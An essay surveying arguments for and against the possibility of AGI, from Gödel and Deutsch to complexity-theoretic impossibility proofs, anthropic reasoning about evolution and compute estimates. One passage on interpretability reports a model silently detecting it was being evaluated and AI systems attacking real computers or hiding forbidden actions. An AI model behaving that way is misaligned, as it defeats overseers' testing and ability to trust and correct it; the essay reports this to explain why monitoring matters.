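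Critics mostly object to the last step. Mathematicians might follow a sound algorithm without being able to discover it or confirm that it is sound. Penrose found it hard to believe that natural selection had given people such an algorithm. Having one is less surprising if it is spread over billions of nerve cells that nobody has fully mapped.

Gödel was more careful than either of them. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded from his theorems only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim that his theorems proved it.

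Gödel's version leaves room for a machine that equals human mathematicians. Suppose a machine, M, can prove exactly the theorems that humans could ever prove. If M is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Humans cannot prove it either, even with the whole program in front of them, because they can prove only what M can. They therefore cannot use Lucas's trick to prove something M cannot. Gödel accepted that such a machine might exist and that people might even find it by experience. They could test it on one problem after another and never find a mistake, but they could not prove that it was their equal or that all its theorems were correct.

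William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, treats whether computers can match human thought as a mathematical question. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), he holds that only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of thinking is beyond computation. No such argument is as widely accepted as the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

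### Deutsch's missing philosophy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, has no doubt that AGI is possible. Brains are physical objects, and he argues that the laws of physics allow a universal computer to imitate any physical object as closely as we like. But in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that researchers would not build AGI without a breakthrough in philosophy, because nobody knows how people create new explanations.

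Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting them from repeated observations. Deutsch gave the example of calendars. Throughout the first part of his life, every year he saw began with "19", but he expected the change to "20" because he understood how calendars worked. He therefore thought it a mistake to hope that a program would become a thinker by finding more and more patterns in its experience. He also thought that programmers could not specify the ability to think by its results. They can easily state what a chess program should achieve, but anyone who could state which new theory of physics a program should produce would already have the theory. He wrote that trying to build AGI without knowing how it would work was like expecting skyscrapers to fly if people made them tall enough.

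Deutsch is right that nobody can list the correct theories in advance, but Ashby's argument about selection applies here too, because people can design a test that picks out a good answer without knowing the answer themselves. Physicists, for example, test theories by checking their predictions. Deutsch's own account of thinking, in which people make guesses and discard the bad ones, is a kind of selection.

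Deutsch pointed out in the essay that whatever lets humans create explanations must lie in the fairly small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This gave him hope that only one idea might be missing. But evolution produced those differences without any theory of knowledge. Deutsch may still be right that the methods of 2012, or today's, cannot produce a mind that explains things. That would be a fault in those methods, and it would not mean that the philosophy has to come first.

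### Landgrebe and Smith's case against a model of the mind

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Deutsch. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They hold that engineers could build it only by emulating the human mind and brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and they say no mathematics can model such systems well enough.

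They call a system complex, roughly, if its behaviour depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and if averaging over it loses essential information. Turbulence in a fluid is among the simplest examples. Language is another, and they argue that nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. They think approximations will not help, because the results drift away from reality exponentially fast.

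Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have confused two meanings of "cannot". Their evidence shows at most that nobody can model such systems with today's mathematics, but their conclusion requires that no mathematics could ever do it. To establish that, they would need to derive a contradiction from the assumption that such a model exists, as mathematicians do when they prove a problem unsolvable, and they offer no such proof. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

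He also denies that AGI needs a perfect model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. They point out that machines with inadequate models of language may miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people under pressure do such things too. Every model leaves something out, and often has to. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas in the balloon would be worse off than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure.

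Landgrebe and Smith's point about exponential errors holds for forecasting the weather on a particular day three months ahead, because small errors ruin the forecast. But a program with those errors can still produce realistic weather, with plausible storms in plausible places. Similarly, a machine would have the forecaster's problem if it had to predict exactly what a certain person would say next month, but not if it only had to hold a sensible conversation, because many different replies would do.

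Landgrebe and Smith's claim about conversation has already fared badly. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately over whole conversations, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. He did not think that statistical learning alone would produce AGI, and he expected that researchers would have to combine it with older methods based on explicit rules. He argues only that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown AGI to be impossible, which does not show that anybody can build it. Other researchers have claimed to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data would take too much computation, but their argument does not address whether people must understand the mind first.

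### Building first and explaining later

Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could properly explain them. By 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, had a steam engine pumping water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. People already knew something about air pressure, but nobody had a correct theory of heat. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of the limits on such engines in 1824, when many scientists still thought heat was a fluid. Physicists settled the basic laws of thermodynamics only around 1850.

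Engineers improved the engine in the meantime. In the 1770s John Smeaton nearly doubled its efficiency, largely by building a small one and testing changes to its parts one at a time. Landgrebe and Smith themselves list steam engines among the systems that nobody can fully model, and Rapaport observes that this has never stopped people from building them. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Allen and Greaves used bird flight to make the opposite point, but they were talking about simulating a bird, which an aeroplane doesn't do.

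The steam engine shows that people don't always have to understand something before they can build it. It doesn't settle whether they could build a mind that way, because minds are far more complicated than pumps and Newcomen at least knew how each part of his engine contributed to the result.

Current AI is a closer comparison, because its makers know much less about how their products work than Newcomen did about his. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind their models' abilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify these mechanisms after a network has been trained, by breaking it into components and tracing how they interact.

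Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known teams in this field. For years the team's main aim was to understand fully how a model works. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the team now gave priority to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

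The models became more capable anyway. For example, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So engineers can produce new intellectual abilities in a machine, and keep improving them, while their best specialists cannot fully explain how it works. Anyone who replies that these abilities do not add up to general intelligence needs to explain why general intelligence would require understanding when every ability so far has come without it.

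Some researchers think networks are easier to understand than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that neurons, the small units that make up a network, are hopelessly tangled. That evidence included a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that early model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he could easily interpret at least 99 per cent of them. He now believes researchers can understand most neurons in even the largest models.

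Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron does is still some way from knowing what billions of them do together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also warns that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on commercial models with secret designs. Even if Cammarata is right, his work counts against the claim that people must understand the mind before they can build one, because engineers had built and improved these networks for years before he found out what their neurons were doing.

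### What makers lose without understanding

The most obvious drawback of working without a theory is that makers do not know what they have made. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021, in a passage that testingthewaters quotes, that creators and users were still routinely discovering abilities, including harmful ones, in large models years after training. Developers can forecast fairly well how a larger network and more data will reduce the average error in predicting text, but they are much worse at forecasting which new abilities will come with that improvement.

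AI developers also find it hard to give assurances about how their models will behave. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it, but AI developers rely mainly on tests. These cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic has found signs of such detection by translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. When the researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before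 its release, they found cases in which the model had detected that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

The method gives partial understanding of a finished model. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their findings by other means. Anthropic already uses similar tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a safeguard is needed in practice. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators had to work out the causes afterwards.

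The lack of a theory also makes it hard to know whether AGI is within reach. Before Carnot, engineers could improve a steam engine but could not calculate how much improvement was possible. AI developers have no equivalent of Carnot's analysis for intelligence, so they cannot calculate whether a larger training run will produce a general mind. They have to pay for the run and test the result.

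## Is human-level intelligence too hard to learn from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can make a program that thinks as people do by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the work would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They accept that such a program is possible in principle, since they grant that thinking is a form of computation. But they think it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will resemble a human mind.

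Like Bringsjord's argument, the proof would also apply to a far more capable civilisation with ordinary computers, so it wouldn't support the threshold claim. But it would mean that nobody could build a human-like mind by training a machine on human data.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows as the input gets longer. A method that takes n² steps for an input of n bits needs 10,000 steps for 100 bits. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years, and each extra bit would double the time. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise it is intractable, even if a computer could solve it eventually.

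Van Rooij and colleagues use NP-hardness as evidence of intractability. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and her data contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She also knows that the kind of program she wants exists.

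The formal version represents each situation, s, as a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might display in situation s. The examples come from a probability distribution, D, which determines how often each situation arises and what people do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

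Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat that probability. She only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be small, provided they shrink no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

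This is a very low standard. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice is right 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program has to be right only 1.01 per cent of the time. If δ is also 1/n², her method has to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the problem of learning human-level intelligence from data "AI-by-Learning", and their result that it is intractable the "Ingenia Theorem", after an imagined engineer, Dr Ingenia. They reason that real engineers have worse data and higher standards than she does, so the real problem must be at least as hard as hers.

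### How the proof works

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as somewhat unnatural and unconnected with human thought. A source produces pairs, each with a string of n bits and a label of 0 or 1. We know in advance that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true.

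Perfection may be hard to tell from chance, because even if a perfect program exists, the labels may look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't already have it. Van Rooij and colleagues take the intractability of this problem from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which answered an old question about how hard it is to learn programs from examples.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. The method would return a program, which we could test on fresh pairs. We could repeat this many times and keep the best program.

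If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find one that beats the coin. If, for example, it reaches 51 per cent accuracy in one run out of a hundred, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. Testing each program on a million fresh pairs is enough to tell 51 per cent from 50. If no short program can beat the coin, none of the thousand will. Running the method a thousand times and testing the results would therefore be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

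Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems, which were trained for a limited time, must fail even the theorem's low standard. They call these systems "decoys", which may look impressive but must be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject building a mind one ability at a time, because engineers who could quickly make and join all the parts would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

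### Telling bright images from dark ones

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, found a gap in the argument, which uses D in two different senses (Guerzhoy, 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*). Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. Their appendix requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution".

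The proof needs that requirement because it gives her method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on those pairs, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything a fast program can do, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. It doesn't rule out a fast method that learns human behaviour.

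To show how much goes wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with something trivial. Suppose Dr. Ingenia wants a program that tells bright images from dark ones. Each pixel has an intensity from 0 to 255, and an image is bright if its average intensity is above 128. An image with four pixels of 200, 180, 90 and 150 averages 155, so it is bright. The situations are images, the behaviours are the answers "bright" and "dark", and D is a distribution of images paired with their correct answers.

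The rest of the proof stays the same. If she had a fast method for this task, we could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the programs it returned and so solve an intractable problem. The same reasoning implies that nobody can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

But a simple program can learn this easily. It calculates the average intensity of each example and puts a cut-off between the brightest image marked "dark" and the darkest one marked "bright". With 1,000 examples whose averages are spread evenly over the scale, neighbouring averages are about a quarter of a unit apart, so the cut-off will be very close to 128 and the program will misjudge roughly one new image in a thousand at most. If we gave this program the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, it would probably find no useful cut-off, but that wouldn't make it worse at judging images.

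Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the proof were right, learning to classify them would be intractable, yet researchers trained a neural network to do it in 2012. In principle, they might have solved an intractable problem by luck, but luck could not explain learning to tell light from dark.

Human behaviour is far more complicated than brightness, but the proof does not use this fact. It assumes only that a computer can draw examples from D quickly. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij treats this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy replies that it still allows distributions that could not describe people, such as ones in which people mostly produce ungrammatical strings of symbols.

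### Hard problems with easy cases

Computer scientists usually prove a problem hard by considering its worst cases. If a problem is NP-hard, every fast method fails on some of its cases, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. But the case we care about may not be one of them.

Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula is true. One clause might be "A or B or C". The problem is NP-hard in general but easy if no clause contains more than two variables. If the clause is "A or B" and we make A false, B has to be true, which may settle a variable in another clause, and a computer can follow the chain. With "A or B or C", making A false still leaves a choice between B and C, and such choices multiply. So we have to look at a particular formula's structure before calling it hard.

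The search for mathematical proofs is similar. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines the argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is provably complex. That argument concerns an infinite collection of possible theorems, and computers have still proved particular ones. In 1996, for instance, a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s.

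Learning raises a further difficulty, because a learner draws random examples and needs to do well on typical ones. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, note that this has made it challenging to derive the hardness of learning from standard worst-case assumptions. They do derive some such results, about whether fast learning methods need more examples than slow ones. It may therefore be possible to prove that a particular learning problem is hard, but the proof has to be about that problem.

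Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is hard to learn, though he doesn't claim that its structure makes it easy.

### What inductive bias adds

Any set of examples fits many rules. A learner that has seen 2, 4 and 8 might expect 16 next because each number is double the last, or 14 because the gaps grow by two each time. The examples alone can't determine which rule is right, so every learning method needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The program that judged brightness had an extremely strong bias because it considered only average intensity.

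The no-free-lunch theorem states formally that no bias suits every problem, but a bias that suits a particular problem can make it much easier to learn. The network that classified ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, which means it looked for the same small patterns all over an image, so once it could detect an edge in one corner, it could detect the same edge anywhere. A detector for a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours needs 363 weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image needs 150,528, and what it learned about one corner would not carry over to the others. The convolutional design works well because objects in photographs look much the same wherever they appear. If somebody shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the labels would be just as predictable in principle, but this bias would no longer help.

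Van Rooij and colleagues allow for inductive bias by letting Dr. Ingenia choose a method with any bias she likes. But in their proof, her method must work for every possible distribution, and no bias can help with all of them. A suitable bias might exist for human behaviour alone. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find one good enough for AGI. He claims only that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible.

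### What a repaired proof would need

A sound proof would have to begin with an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Nobody has one, and without it mathematicians can't show that learning human behaviour would solve a problem already known to be hard.

It might be enough to show that people sometimes do something no fast method can learn from examples. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to work backwards from the output. If people can carry out any algorithm, they can compute hash functions. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads, because human working memory is small. They could use pen and paper, but then their written steps might be part of the data, which would make the task easier to learn. The data might even include computer code for the same algorithm.

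Leaving out the steps could make learning impossible for uninteresting reasons. Suppose a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. No person or machine can learn to predict the result without the key, so a machine that failed at it would be no less human-like. The proof would have to show that something that matters to human intelligence is unlearnable, and that no practical learning method has the right inductive bias for it.

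Until somebody does this, the theorem sets no minimum on the difficulty of the real problem. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in several ways, but they also required her method to work on every distribution, which may make her task much harder. Their argument against building a mind one ability at a time relies on the theorem, so it fails for the same reason.

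Even a sound proof might not rule out AGI. Van Rooij and colleagues define success as behaving as people do, whereas Legg's minimum standard requires only that a machine can do what people can do. A machine might do those things in its own way, as AlphaZero does at chess.

### What remains of the claim

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that they have shown that training human-level AI is intractable, and that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

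Van Rooij and Guest softened some of their wording before publication. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way, though they allowed in a footnote that AI may imitate people on well-defined tasks. In the published article, they wrote that the systems "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable *domain-general* way, meaning across the whole range of human activities. The softer wording brings their claim closer to something experiments could test, but the theorem still doesn't prove it.

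Without the theorem, the view that present systems are decoys has to rest on evidence about those systems. Van Rooij and Guest cite a 2024 experiment by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, who concluded that the language models they tested were insensitive to the meaning underlying a text. Such results count against those models, but they can't show that all later ones will fail. In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues also argued that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. If that is a rule for interpreting results, no result could count against their view.

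They argue more convincingly that a program that imitates people might predict what they will do without working as their minds do. In the same way, people could predict the tides from tables long before they knew that the Moon's gravity caused them. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, whether or not the model is intelligent.

Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. Deutsch's argument that a universal computer can imitate any physical object shows that a program equivalent to a brain is possible, but not that anybody can find it with the time and data available.

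*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If the usual belief that NP-hard problems are intractable implies that producing such creatures is intractable, then either that belief is false or people exist through an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the belief, but his earlier paper suggests a simpler explanation, that this particular problem was never intractable. Evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly refute a claim about learning from such data. It does count against the broader claim that no method can tractably make a human-level mind, unless we exist by extraordinary luck.

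## What does the evolution of human intelligence show?

Evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once, starting from matter that had none. Chalmers turned this fact into an argument in 2010, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the earlier paper whose critics he later answered:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI of at least that level before long.
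3. So there will be such AI before long, unless something prevents people from using their abilities.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Things that might prevent AI include disasters and a decision not to build it. He thinks people should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because evolution had no foresight.

The first premise is enough to refute the superior-maker claim, as Kelly accepts, because natural selection has no intelligence. It also refutes the understanding claim as a general rule, since nothing understood minds before they evolved. Chalmers is more cautious. He says in a footnote that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he reserves the word "creation" for something more direct. A defender of the superior-maker claim could therefore limit it to makers who design on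 purpose, but would then have to explain why having a purpose makes a maker less capable.

Evolution produced human intelligence, but that alone doesn't show that people can build general artificial intelligence. Colliding continents raised the Himalayas without any intelligence, and people still can't build a mountain range. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals, and it may also have involved luck. So the argument needs reasons to think that evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck, and that people can either do as much work as evolution did or avoid most of it.

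### The intelligent-design reply

Supporters of intelligent design deny that evolution alone produced human intelligence, which they attribute to a greater intelligence behind nature. They often argue that only a mind could have supplied the information in human DNA, including much of what is needed to grow a brain. The Technium notes that many mystics hold a similar view, in which earthly minds are local expressions of an "Over Mind". If either group is right, every earthly mind is less than its source, and human evolution does not refute the claim that only a superior intelligence can make a mind.

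However, selection can supply information without a mind. Suppose half the moths in a wood are pale and half are dark, and soot has blackened the trees. If birds find and eat all the pale ones, the survivors' genes contain one bit of information about the wood that the original population's genes lacked. Mutations keep producing new variants, the surroundings determine which survive, and the information builds up over many generations. Ashby's chess machine would have gained its skill from the results of its games in the same way.

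A supporter of intelligent design may accept this for moths and deny it for brains. That claim about biology needs evidence that no series of useful small steps leads from simple nervous systems to complex ones. A general rule that intelligence comes only from greater intelligence can't serve as that evidence, because the designer would then need a greater designer, and so on without end. Making an exception for the designer would mean that the rule isn't general.

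A designer's existence also wouldn't show that humans can't build AGI, since the designer might have made people capable of it. Kelly observes that this view doesn't help anyone who has to program a machine.

Chalmers deals with such objections by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. People who believe that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck will then reject the first premise. Biologists have good evidence against supernatural help, but luck is harder to rule out.

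### Why our existence says little about luck

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Suppose a trillion planets have life. If intelligence is easy to evolve and arises on one in ten of them, 100 billion planets have someone who can ask the question. If it is hard to evolve and arises on one in a billion, only a thousand do.

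Whether intelligence evolved on 100 billion planets or only a thousand, every observer will find that it evolved on her own, because nobody exists on the other planets to observe a failure. The probability of her finding this is therefore 1 under both hypotheses, so it should not change how likely she thinks each one is.

Unlike us, an astronomer who picked one of the trillion planets at random and found intelligent life on it would have strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The chance of finding it would be 0.1 if intelligence is easy to evolve and 0.000000001 if it is hard, so her discovery would favour the easy hypothesis by 100 million to one. Earth is not a random pick in this sense, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve. The evolutionary argument is tempting because we overlook this.

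This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that our existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. If every inhabited planet has the same number of people, the easy hypothesis gives 100 million times as many observers as the hard one. Under the self-indication assumption, this raises the odds of the easy hypothesis over the hard one by a factor of 100 million, even before we consider the fossil record.

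Shulman and Bostrom give an extreme example. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily with one on which it evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the other evidence made the second hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepted the self-indication assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Many people will see these implications as a reason to reject the assumption, but philosophers have not settled the matter. Without the assumption, we need evidence beyond the fact that we exist to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

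### Intelligence in other animals

The selection effect guarantees that every step needed to produce us happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice or in animals outside our ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. Suppose it exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the planets that have observers like us. People could exist without bats, so if echolocation were rare, 99 per cent of observers would not find it on their planet. Since we do find it, the odds that it is common rather than rare become 100 times what they were.

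The same reasoning applies to complex cognition. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

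Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which the same signal meant different things in different settings. After a delay, the cuttlefish saw the signal again and had to recall where they had learned each meaning to choose correctly. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, the structure that supports this kind of memory in mammals.

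Biologists debated for decades whether birds and mammals inherited their complex brain circuits from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the main structures involved develop from different areas of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), he concluded that these structures evolved independently. Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 support his conclusion. Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* reports that the researchers compared the genes each type of neuron uses. They found that birds had kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but that most of their excitatory neurons, which transmit information in the pallium, had evolved separately.

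So the step from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal was probably not a freak event. Shulman and Bostrom caution, however, that the common ancestor already had neurons and might also have had some obscure feature, acquired by extraordinary luck, that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for instance, evolved in many lines of animals, but they all use proteins inherited from a common ancestor. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that central nervous systems evolved separately in our line and in the one that includes insects and octopuses. If so, the common ancestor contributed less than it seems, though it may still have contributed the neurons.

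Crow or octopus intelligence might also not lead to general intelligence, just as a chess program doesn't lead to a general reasoner. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the popular idea that a single general intelligence has evolved repeatedly in different animals. If the cleverness of crows and octopuses is a collection of skills suited to their ways of life, it is weaker evidence about how hard general intelligence is to produce.

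No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction.

### What the timing suggests

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably rare, since it appeared so late on Earth. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably be habitable for only another billion or so. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. It would be a coincidence if it usually took about as long as planets stay habitable. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that most planets become uninhabitable before it evolves.

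His model also limits how many hard steps there could have been, where a hard step is one expected to take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. If n such steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, a fraction of roughly (t/T)ⁿ will have succeeded by time t. Humans appeared after about 80 per cent of Earth's period. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of successful planets would have finished that early. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would have. If the model is right, evolution is therefore very unlikely to have needed a long series of hard steps.

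A single very improbable step in evolution would be enough to make intelligence very rare, and we can't tell from its timing how improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even a lock that takes a million years to pick on average will have taken the successful people only 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

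Using the model, Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Others might have come much earlier, for example at the origin of life, which AI developers do not have to repeat.

### How much computation evolution used

If evolution needed no extraordinary luck, one way to build AGI would be to repeat it on a computer. Researchers have tried to estimate the cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers use to train AI. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the best-known estimate in full. Cotra assumed that for most of the past billion years a typical animal had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. She took 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ operations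 a second, for 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that animals have 10²⁵ neurons in total, by assuming 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplying by ten to cover other animals. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or between 3×10³⁸ and 3×10⁵¹ operations in total, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. The lower figure is probably too low, because even the least demanding neuron model they describe, at about one operation a second, would bring the total to 3×10⁴¹.

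In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentoring programme, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate how much computation the solar energy reaching Earth could have powered if every organism had been as efficient as a human brain, or as a whole human body. They treat the results as upper limits because most organisms are probably less efficient.

For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest training run by known computation. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates from the available hardware that a more recent model, probably Claude Mythos 5, used somewhat more computation in the first stage of its training.

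| Source | What it measures | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Sempere | Animal nervous systems, mostly worm-sized | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years | 3×10³⁸ to 3×10⁵¹ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight, used as efficiently as a human brain | at most 6×10⁴⁰ |
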